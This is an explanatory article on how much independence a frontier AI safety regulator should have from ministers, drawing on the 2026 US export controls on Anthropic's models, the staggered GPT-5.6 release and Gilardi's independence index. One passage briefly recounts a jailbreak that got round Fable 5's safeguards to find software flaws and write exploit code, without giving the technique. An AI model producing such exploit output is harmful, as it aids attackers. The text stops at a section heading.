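# Statutory independence and political direction of a frontier AI safety regulator

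## What a frontier AI safety regulator would decide, and who decides now

A frontier AI safety regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce safety requirements on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has one at national level, and the nearest equivalent in the European Union is an office of the EU's executive. Proposals to create one raise the old public law problem of how much control ministers should keep over a regulator. Here, "minister" means the elected or politically appointed head of the executive responsible for the field, which in the United States is the President or a cabinet secretary. A legislature can grant the regulator statutory independence, which is freedom from ministerial control that only a change to the law can remove. It can also let ministers direct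 the regulator, through anything from general policy statements to orders about a single company.

Only a few companies build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A developer trains a model with very large amounts of data and computing power, tests it and then releases it, usually by letting customers use it over the internet while it stays on servers that the company controls. This lets the developer withdraw the model from every user within hours. The US government became involved in 2026 mainly because of cybersecurity risks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

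Governments can give the job of overseeing such models to a ministry, an office inside a ministry, or an arm's-length body. A minister runs a ministry (a department, in American usage) and answers for what it does. An office inside a ministry may have its own name, director and specialist staff, but the minister can give it orders like any other part of the ministry. An arm's-length body is outside that chain of command, though a ministry usually funds and sponsors it. The word "regulator" describes a body's powers, not its place in government. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates carmakers from inside the US Department of Transportation, while many arm's-length bodies, such as museums and research funders, are not regulators.

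### The decisions at issue

Some decisions a frontier AI safety regulator might make are general rules that bind every developer meeting their criteria. Others concern a single company, and several combine both.

| Decision | What it involves | General rule or single company |
|---|---|---|
| Setting risk thresholds | Fixing the level of capability or danger at which legal duties begin | General rule |
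| Demanding access to models | Requiring a developer to open a model and its safeguards to testing | The duty is general; each demand concerns one company |
| Licensing evaluators | Approving outside organisations to test models | The criteria are general; each licence concerns one evaluator |
| Ordering a pause in training or testing | Stopping work on a model while the regulator examines a danger | Usually one company; a pause for all developers is a general rule |
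| Delaying a release | Holding back a finished model, or limiting its first users | One company |
| Suspending a service | Taking a model already in use away from its customers | One company |
| Imposing penalties | Fining a developer for breaking a rule | The scale of fines is general; each fine concerns one company |

With so few developers, the two kinds of decision can be hard to separate. If only one model in the world exceeds a capability threshold, whoever sets the threshold has in effect decided that model's case.

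### The bodies that exist

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Ministers created it in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, inside the department responsible for technology, and no Act defines its functions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI helped test the safeguards of Fable 5 before launch. But it cannot require developers to give it access, and if it found a model dangerous, it could only advise. Ministers could close it or change its task without asking Parliament.

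The EU has gone further in law. Its AI Act provides for information requests, model evaluations and fines. The AI Office, which does this work for general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission.

AISI's American counterpart is a small centre within the Commerce Department's standards institute. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the advocacy group ARI welcomed as a continuation of the centre's core mission. It was still CAISI during the events of mid-2026, but Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

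The centre's legal basis is weak. The Commerce Department set it up by administrative decision, and it still had no statute on 25 June 2026, when the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put it into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Its budget is also small. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, while IFP, a think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million.

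The centre's recent history suggests how little protection such an office has. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after three months, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Two former officials later told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the President could bring it prominence and money, and both may be right. No Act sets the centre's name, its duty to publish or its line of reporting, so all of this could happen without a vote in Congress.

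CAISI tests models but does not rule on them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, spreads the decisions across other parts of the government. According to the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It created no new power of delay or suspension, but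 ten days after it was signed the Commerce Department used an older one.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in part by News Times (2026), restricted the export of either model to any destination and to any "foreign person" wherever located, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

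The instrument was an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the two provisions the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

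It is doubtful that either provision reached this far. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or source code. BIS had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The government could reply that a rival might extract the technology indirectly by training its own model on many of Fable's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is a stretch, because BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the authority plausible, partly because some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But it also points out that in January the House had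 felt it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) attributes the difficulty to export controls themselves, because they regulate transfers across borders and a frontier model can stay in the United States while customers everywhere use it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

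According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both sides agree that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, that the company had refused, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and that, when it ran the same tests on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is correct, the order removed a capability that attackers could get elsewhere. The government published no evidence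 that could be used to check Anthropic's claim.

It is also unclear who in the government weighed the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and denied that a phone call had prompted it. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said the law required none for this type of letter. Four House members, two from each party, had already questioned that view in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo. They read the statute on emerging technology as requiring both an interagency process and public notice. They also asked whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given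 a chance to fix the fault first, and who in the administration would decide when access could resume.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, since no safeguard in the industry stops every such technique. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Suspicion of unequal treatment strengthened this second objection. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the new controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models of similar ability. These facts don't prove a vendetta, but with only a private letter and no published criteria, neither the company's critics nor its defenders could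 establish whether the government had treated it unfairly.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. In exchange, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this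 change and, Anthropic says, judged both extraordinarily strong, which is in tension with the decision to suspend the model. Pressure to reopen access also came from within the executive, including from the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to limit its next model series, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. The offices cited security. This was a request, not an order, and the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described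 Sol, the flagship of the series, as the company's most capable model for cybersecurity, but placed it below the company's own critical threshold. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

Neither office cited a legal power, and OpenAI called its compliance voluntary. The company submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Fable 5 was still off the market that week, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary path.

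OpenAI objected that the arrangement kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default. CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released them generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not specify any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Nextgov had asked the company whether it had altered the models themselves and received no reply (*OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026). The changes may have been to Sol, to its safeguards or only to its release plan.

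After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "green light" for the launch, a White House official replied that no permission was required or granted and that companies alone decided when to release their models. That accurately describes the executive order. It also means that nobody had to give reasons for the delay and that OpenAI had no decision to appeal. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules.

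### Dividing the decisions by statute

Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to supply standards and a defined process if the federal government was to switch frontier models on and off. Such a statute would have to assign each decision separately. Ministers might set the risk threshold, since how much danger a country will accept is a political judgement, and a regulator might then decide whether a particular model exceeds it. It is harder to say who should decide to suspend a service. Judging whether a jailbreak is serious is a technical matter, but a warning that a hostile state is already using it may reach ministers first, in a form they cannot publish. Should a minister who receives such a warning be able to order a suspension, or only ask the regulator to consider one? If the minister can order it, what grounds must the order state, how long may it last, and who may review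 it?

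## What independence from government consists of

A statute makes a regulator independent through several provisions, and a regulator can have some without the others. The seven most important determine who appoints the head, how long the head serves, who can dismiss the head and on what grounds, who sets the budget, who hires the staff, who may give the regulator orders, and who may reverse its decisions.

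The rules on appointment, term and dismissal determine what a regulator's leaders can gain or lose from a minister. A minister with sole power to appoint the head can choose someone who already agrees with the government, and may then never need to give an order. If the term is longer than the gap between elections, a new government will usually inherit a head it did not choose. A head who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Removal protection is a rule that the head or members may lose their posts only for stated causes, such as misconduct. Without it, a long term offers little security because the minister can cut it short.

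Control of money and staff lets a ministry put pressure on a regulator without dismissing its head. Testing frontier models takes scarce specialists, and a ministry that must approve each hire can slow the work. Annual budgets give ministers a chance each year to show displeasure. Commbox's *Being an Independent Regulator*, a summary of an OECD survey, reports that 88% of the regulators surveyed are funded one year at a time.

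Ministers can affect a regulator's decisions directly through policy directions, individual instructions and overrides. A policy direction is a ministerial statement of general policy that the regulator must follow, or take into account, in every case of a given kind. An individual instruction is a ministerial order on how to decide one case or treat one company. An override is a power to set aside or replace a decision after the regulator has made it. Overrides are usually easier to see than instructions, because anyone can compare the regulator's decision with the minister's. If a minister gives an instruction in private, the decision goes out in the regulator's name and the public may never learn that the minister made it.

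The provisions also depend on one another. Even if an Act forbids the minister to give individual instructions, a head whom the minister can dismiss at will has good reason to treat a suggestion as an order. AISI has none of these protections in statute.

### Independence, impartiality and accountability

In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop define political independence as the degree to which an agency makes its day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians or regard for their preferences. The everyday meaning of independence is broader and often includes three other things.

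A body can be independent of government and still depend on industry. An evaluator that a developer hires to test its models may take no orders from ministers, but it relies on the developer for its income. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, therefore ask whether the outsiders who check a frontier laboratory, including those who work inside its building, take its money or answer to it. Public bodies face a similar problem when staff move to and from the firms they oversee. Commbox reports that over half the regulators in the OECD survey placed no restrictions on where professional staff worked before or after their time at the regulator. The risk is probably higher in frontier AI, where a few companies employ many of the people who could do the regulator's work.

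Impartiality means treating like cases alike, whoever the parties are, and it is separate from independence. A passport office inside a ministry takes orders from a minister and can still apply the same rules to every applicant. When critics suspected in June 2026 that the US government had singled out Anthropic, they were questioning the government's impartiality. An independent regulator would have been further from the government's quarrel with Anthropic, but the regulator's head could still have held a personal grudge against the company.

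An independent regulator can still be accountable, meaning that it has a duty to explain its decisions and face consequences for bad ones. It can have to explain itself to Parliament without having to follow a minister's instructions. The Bank of England, for example, sets interest rates without a minister's approval, but it publishes the minutes of its rate-setting meetings and its governor answers questions from a committee of MPs.

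### Gilardi's index

Political scientists have tried to measure formal independence, the independence a regulator has on paper. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) presents the best-known index for regulators, adapted from earlier work on central banks. The index consists of 21 questions about an agency's legal position, with each answer scored from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent).

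The questions fall into five groups, which Gilardi calls dimensions. Six questions concern the head of the agency, and the same six come up again for the members of its management board. Four concern relations with government and parliament, and four concern money and organisation. The last dimension has only one question: whether the agency regulates its field alone or shares the job. The score for each dimension is the average of its answers, and the overall score is the average of the five dimensions:

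Overall score = (head + board + relations + money and organisation + powers) ÷ 5

The table applies Gilardi's scores to two invented agencies. One Act sets up a Frontier AI Office outside the ministry, but its director and management board serve at the minister's pleasure. Another Act sets up a Frontier AI Commission, whose chair and board members have fixed terms.

| Question | Office | Commission |
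|---|---|---|
| Head: length of term | At the minister's discretion: 0.20 | Six years: 0.80 |
| Head: who appoints | One minister: 0.00 | Government and parliament together: 0.75 |
| Head: grounds for dismissal | Any: 0.00 | Only grounds unrelated to policy: 0.67 |
| Head: other government posts | The Act is silent: 0.00 | Not allowed: 1.00 |
| Head: renewal | More than once: 0.00 | Not allowed: 1.00 |
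| Head: must the appointee be independent? | No: 0.00 | Yes: 1.00 |
| Average for the head | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Average for the board (same six answers) | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Does the Act call the agency independent? | No: 0.00 | Yes: 1.00 |
| Duties to the government | Annual report for approval: 0.33 | Annual report for information: 0.67 |
| Duties to parliament | Annual report for information: 0.67 | Annual report for information: 0.67 |
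| Who, other than a court, can overturn decisions? | The government, without conditions: 0.00 | Nobody: 1.00 |
| Average for relations | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Source of budget | Government: 0.00 | Government and industry fees: 0.50 |
| Control of budget | Agency and government: 0.33 | Audit office: 0.67 |
| Internal organisation | Agency and government: 0.50 | Agency: 1.00 |
| Hiring and firing of staff | Agency and government: 0.50 | Agency: 1.00 |
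| Average for money and organisation | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Powers: who regulates the field? | Agency and government: 0.25 | Agency alone: 1.00 |
| Overall score | 0.18 | 0.87 |

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 real regulators in 17 West European countries, using questionnaires that their officials filled in. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself, and without them the average rises to about 0.52. The invented Commission would have scored highest in the sample, while the Office would have scored well below the typical separate agency.

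### What an average hides

If the Commission's Act also said that "the minister may direct the Commission how to decide any case," the minister could order the Commission to clear a model that its own tests had found dangerous, or to suspend one that it had found safe. The Commission's score would still be 0.87, because none of the 21 questions covers who may give the agency orders.

A strict scorer might count the clause under other headings, on the grounds that the Commission now shares its powers with the government, is fully accountable to it, and makes decisions that the government can in effect overturn. Marking it down on all three would lower its score to 0.64. This equals the score for Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, in Gilardi's 2002 article, and is still far above the European average. The Commission's long terms, protected posts and separate staff make up for the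 lost points, although none of them would let it refuse the order.

Government overrides have very little weight in the index. The question about overturning decisions is one of four in its dimension, so it carries a twentieth of the total. If the government could reverse any of the Commission's decisions without conditions, the score would fall only from 0.87 to 0.82. Sharing powers with the government would lower the score by 0.15, because the question about shared powers makes up a whole dimension by itself.

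The same problem seems to affect real scores. In the 2002 article, the UK's Medicines Control Agency scored 0.70, higher than the Financial Services Authority's 0.56, although the medicines agency was an executive agency of the Department of Health.

Gilardi acknowledged that any way of combining the answers is "unavoidably arbitrary" and chose equal weights as the simplest. An average is reasonable for comparing many agencies and explaining why governments give some more independence than others, which was his purpose, but it is less suited to drafting a statute. Taking the lowest answer instead would not help much, because every regulator funded by the government would score zero, however freely it decided cases. It is more useful to keep the answers separate and begin with whether ministers can instruct the regulator or override its decisions. If they can do either in individual cases,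 the next questions are when they may do so and whether they must do it publicly.

Some of the index's other choices are open to question. A regulator gets full marks on funding if all its money comes from fees on industry. This makes it less dependent on the treasury but may make it more dependent on the firms it regulates. If four developers paid equal fees, each would supply a quarter of the regulator's budget. A regulator also gains points for having no duty to report to anyone, so the index partly counts a lack of accountability as independence.

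Hanretty and Koop also object that the index confuses independence with the extent of an agency's powers, though an agency can have narrow powers and use them freely. They add that it scores a statute's silence as weak independence. The Office in the table scored zero on holding other government posts because its Act did not mention them, the same score it would have received if the Act had expressly allowed them. Yet in a country where everyone expects regulators to be independent, the drafters may have thought the point too obvious to write down. Hanretty and Koop also doubt that appointment by parliament always gives more independence than appointment by the government. A cabinet with a majority may control parliament's choice, and if each party names its own members, the board may become extremely partisan.

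To test such assumptions, they surveyed regulators around the world and analysed answers from 175 of them with a method from educational testing. The method treats a legal provision as a good sign of formal independence if agencies that are independent in other respects tend to have it, just as an exam question is informative if strong students tend to get it right and weak students get it wrong. Four of Gilardi's questions failed this test: the two on who makes appointments, the one on duties to parliament and the one on exclusive powers. Agencies with heavier reporting duties to parliament tended to have more formal independence, which supports the view that accountability and independence are compatible. The most informative item was the length of board members' terms.

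This removes much of the guesswork from the weights, but the method identifies provisions that tend to occur together in statutes, which may not be the ones that would stop a minister from directing the regulator. A minister's power to give individual instructions could be rare, unrelated to everything else in the Act, and still decisive. Hanretty and Koop started from Gilardi's list of questions, which doesn't cover instructions, so their revised measure doesn't either.

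### Scores for AI oversight bodies

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a country's official documents on 25 criteria. One criterion, "Independence and Authority", rates the oversight body from 1 to 5. This single score combines the body's freedom from political influence, its freedom from corporate influence and its legal powers. The top score requires strong statutory independence and broad powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them.

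That leaves no suitable mark for a body with strong legal powers and little independence, such as the EU's AI Office. The item also makes up only 1/120 of the total under the framework's standard weights, so moving from the lowest mark to the highest would raise a country's overall score by about 0.03 on a five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues reduce this problem by advising readers to look at the separate results before the total. They leave the full scoring of countries to later work.

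*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a simpler scale. A jurisdiction gets 10 points for a founding AI safety institute, 8 for an established body, 5 for one the government has announced, 2 for a proposed one and 0 for none. The scale records whether a body exists, so a founding institute gets full marks even if, like AISI, it has no statutory protection.

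### Formal and actual independence

Actual independence is the degree to which a regulator decides without political pressure in practice. It can be higher or lower than the statute suggests. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) point out that drafters in Commonwealth countries often give ministers wide powers that nobody expects them to use regularly, so an agency there may look weak on paper but work quite freely. Elsewhere, politicians may habitually ignore the law. In a comparison of 16 European regulators, *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes Germany's financial regulator as more independent in practice than on paper and Sweden's as less so.

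Political pressure is hard to observe, so researchers often look at when and how often agency heads are replaced. Hanretty and Koop collected the dates of office of 321 heads of 87 West European regulators and calculated two figures for each agency. The first is the share of changes of government that brought a new agency head within six months. The second is the turnover rate, which is one divided by the average number of years a head stays (0.2 for an average of five years). They put both figures on a common scale and averaged them, treating frequent and politically timed departures as signs of low independence.

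After the election of March 2004, a new Greek government replaced the entire board of the country's financial markets regulator. The first figure includes this, but only as one in five, because none of the other four changes of government in the period led to the agency's head leaving.

The six-month limit also misses slower reprisals. Labour came to power in the UK in 1997 and in 2000 chose not to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, whom the Conservatives had appointed. Some observers believed he had refused politically inspired demands for investigations, while others thought he was not up to the job. The turnover rate would reflect his departure but not the reason for it. Heads also retire or leave for better-paid work, which may be common where the regulated companies are rich.

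A long stay is ambiguous too, because ministers have no reason to replace an obedient head. Hanretty and Koop tried to rule this out by examining the 26 heads who had served 12 years or more. Eighteen of them ran agencies that had never changed heads within six months of a change of government, and the biographies of the rest did not suggest subservience. One of them, Sir Gordon Borrie, ran the Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, for much of that time under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour. This suggests that the longest-serving heads did not keep their posts through obedience, but it doesn't show whether the many who served an ordinary term and left quietly were independent.

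Other measures cover influence that departures do not reveal. Ennser-Jedenastik, in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined the party ties of about 700 top appointees at over 100 regulators between 1996 and 2013. Party ties can reveal control that a government gains through the appointment itself, though a party member may still decide cases fairly. Ennser-Jedenastik found that governments were more likely to appoint their own partisans to agencies with greater formal independence, perhaps because they could not expect to control those agencies later. Maggetti's broader approach, which Gilardi and Maggetti describe, measures how often regulators and politicians are in contact, how often people move between the agency and politics, and how far politicians influence the agency's budget, organisation and decisions. It assesses independence from the regulated firms separately, using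 similar questions, so an agency can be rated independent of politicians but not of firms, or the reverse. Assessing each agency this way takes so much work that it is hard to cover enough of them for statistical comparison.

CAISI's recent history would be hard to capture with any one of these measures. The six-month figure would miss the departures of its two directors in 2026, because the government had not changed. The turnover rate would count them but could not show whether political pressure caused them. Informal reporting to the White House would appear only in a study of contacts, if somebody was willing to talk about it.

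A new frontier AI regulator would have no such record. Until it had been through several heads and at least one change of government, outsiders would have to judge it mainly by its statute and by how its people worked. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) argues that legal safeguards can support a "culture of independence" but work only if they shape how leaders and staff behave day to day. It argues that how a regulator recruits, keeps and motivates its staff is central to this.

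## The arguments for and against taking decisions away from ministers

Supporters of an independent regulator argue that ministers may not carry out their threats, may not understand the evidence, may favour one company over another, and may want the technology too much to judge it fairly. The main arguments for leaving decisions with ministers are that accepting a risk on the public's behalf is a political choice, and that voters can remove the politicians who make it. Some critics would trust neither ministers nor a regulator with so much power.

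### Credible commitment

A government can get a worse result by always doing what is best at the time, as the economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never pay for flood defences, people know it will change its mind once the houses are up, so they build them and the government pays.

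A simplified version of their model fits frontier AI. Let x be the amount of safety work a developer does while building a model, π the minister's strictness when the model is ready for release, and S the benefit to society, which depends on both. The developer chooses x according to the π it expects. A minister who could fix π in advance would choose the level at which

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0

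The second term is the value of the extra safety work that strictness prompts. By the time the model is finished, the developer has already chosen its safety work, x, so a minister deciding then ignores that term and solves ∂S/∂π = 0. This leads to a more lenient decision, which developers can anticipate.

Suppose safety work costs a lab 1 and a blocked release costs it 10. If the minister would block an unsafe model only 5% of the time, skipping the work costs the lab 0.5 on average, which is less than the work itself, so the lab skips it. If a regulator would block an unsafe model half the time, skipping the work costs 5 on average, so the lab does the work. The lab does the work whenever the chance of a block is above 10%.

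The example assumes that a lab that does the work gets its model through. If the regulator also blocked 45% of safe models, the work would lower the chance of a block by only five percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.5, so the lab would skip the work again. The regulator must therefore be accurate as well as strict. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to satisfy the US government. If he was right, the threat of a block gave developers little reason to do any particular piece of safety work.

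The argument also assumes that ministers become lenient once a model is finished. They have some reason to be lenient, because a block immediately harms a company, its investors and its customers, while the harm it prevents might never have happened. The US interventions of June 2026 seem to be evidence against this assumption. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks through informal negotiation. The paper cites two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by statute or ordinary agency procedure.

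Kydland and Prescott's problem arises only if releasing the finished model is better than blocking it once the chance to do the safety work cheaply has passed. A minister who learned that a model would probably help someone start a pandemic would have strong reason to block it, and developers would know this. The argument is therefore strongest for moderate risks that early work could have removed but that do not justify withholding a finished model. A minister might also release a very dangerous model because an election was near. Such short-sightedness is a different problem from the one Kydland and Prescott described, though independence might help with it too.

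A regulator would not obviously be any firmer. *Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) sets two conditions for this. The body must not be prone to the same changes of mind as the government, and the government must have no opportunity to influence it. People usually delegate to someone who shares their goals, but a regulator that weighed jobs, investment and safety exactly as the minister does would allow the same models to be released. To be stricter, it would need a narrower duty, such as preventing serious harm, and it would then sometimes block a model that the public would be better off having. Its decisions would also need to last. If ministers reversed nine in ten of the blocks in the example, the chance of a lasting block would fall from 50% to 5%, and the lab would go back to skipping the work.

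An Act also cannot bind the legislature that passed it. Kydland and Prescott saw no way to make future policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affect people today, and they recommended fixed rules, not an independent body. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the idea of commitment to the delegation of power. Majone (2000) argued that the European Commission was becoming more political, that this made its commitments less credible, and that giving more power to independent European agencies was part of the remedy. The same reasoning would now count against keeping the AI Office inside the Commission.

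Repealing an Act takes time and a public vote, so statutory independence can still make it harder for a government to change its mind. How much harder depends on how many people have to agree. Gilardi treats these "veto players" as a partial substitute for delegation, because they make policy more stable even without it. A UK government with a large majority can change policy easily, so it has much to gain from binding itself through delegation, but it can reverse the delegation just as easily. For the United States, Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. If so, a US regulator's threats would be about as credible as the President's own.

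A government that expects to lose power may also delegate so that its policy survives, which Gilardi treats as a separate motive. Binding a successor is harder to defend to voters than binding oneself, because the successor may have won an election by promising a different policy.

Independent bodies have long justified their authority by claiming to be more far-sighted than politicians. *The crisis of long-termism*, an article on the EU, argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated in a period of volatility and emergency government. A frontier AI regulator would probably face such conditions from the start, and might have to improvise as much as any minister.

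### Expertise

Few ministers or legislators can judge the evidence about a frontier model. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*. Representative Ted Lieu replied that by that reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or aircraft.

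Johnson was arguing for partnership with industry, so his remark supports a regulator only if public officials can learn enough to judge the developers. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, thinks they can, by working as bank supervisors do. Supervisors read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings without waiting for a suspected breach, so they build up knowledge over time. But the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator*, calls the US federal government's capacity in this field "woefully deficient". He warns that the usual solution, outsourcing the work to private actors, could let large companies capture the regulator.

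If officials can acquire the expertise, they can do so inside a ministry. The British and American institutes were both parts of government departments, and Ball (2025) acknowledges in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that by most accounts they had hired able staff. The argument for independence therefore has to be that ministers can ignore or silence experts who work for them. For example, Ball writes in his Hyperdimensional essay that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis after the release of Mythos, and could not even communicate with other agencies.

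Independence may help with recruitment too. Wills suggests that talented people will accept lower pay than an AI company would offer if they can serve the public and make decisions that matter. The job is less attractive if a minister regularly overrules them.

### Equal treatment of rival companies

When only a few companies compete, blocking one company's model helps the others. According to Ball, developers recover a significant share of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. A delay of a few weeks can therefore cost a company a lot of money, even if the government finds nothing wrong.

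A company that has quarrelled with the government has the most to fear from leaving decisions with ministers. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that select and kill people without human involvement. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball recounts that the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to give up either restriction. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed him, noted that the government usually reserves this label for companies like Huawei. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that President Trump publicly belittled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September. If Trump's officials decide on Anthropic's next model, the company cannot easily tell whether they object to the model or to the company.

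Fukuyama thought the supply-chain label was imposed for bad political reasons, but that officials with serious security concerns were behind the restrictions on new models that June.

Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would give companies some protection whoever made the decision, and independence would add to it. A minister has many other dealings with the same companies, including defence contracts, investment and public quarrels, and could trade approval of a model for a concession elsewhere, whereas a regulator with a single task has less to trade. A regulator with wide discretion can still be unfair, and Wills lists arbitrary and biased decisions among the risks of supervision. A company that had fallen out with the regulator would have to depend on the criteria and the appeal.

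### The state's own interest in AI

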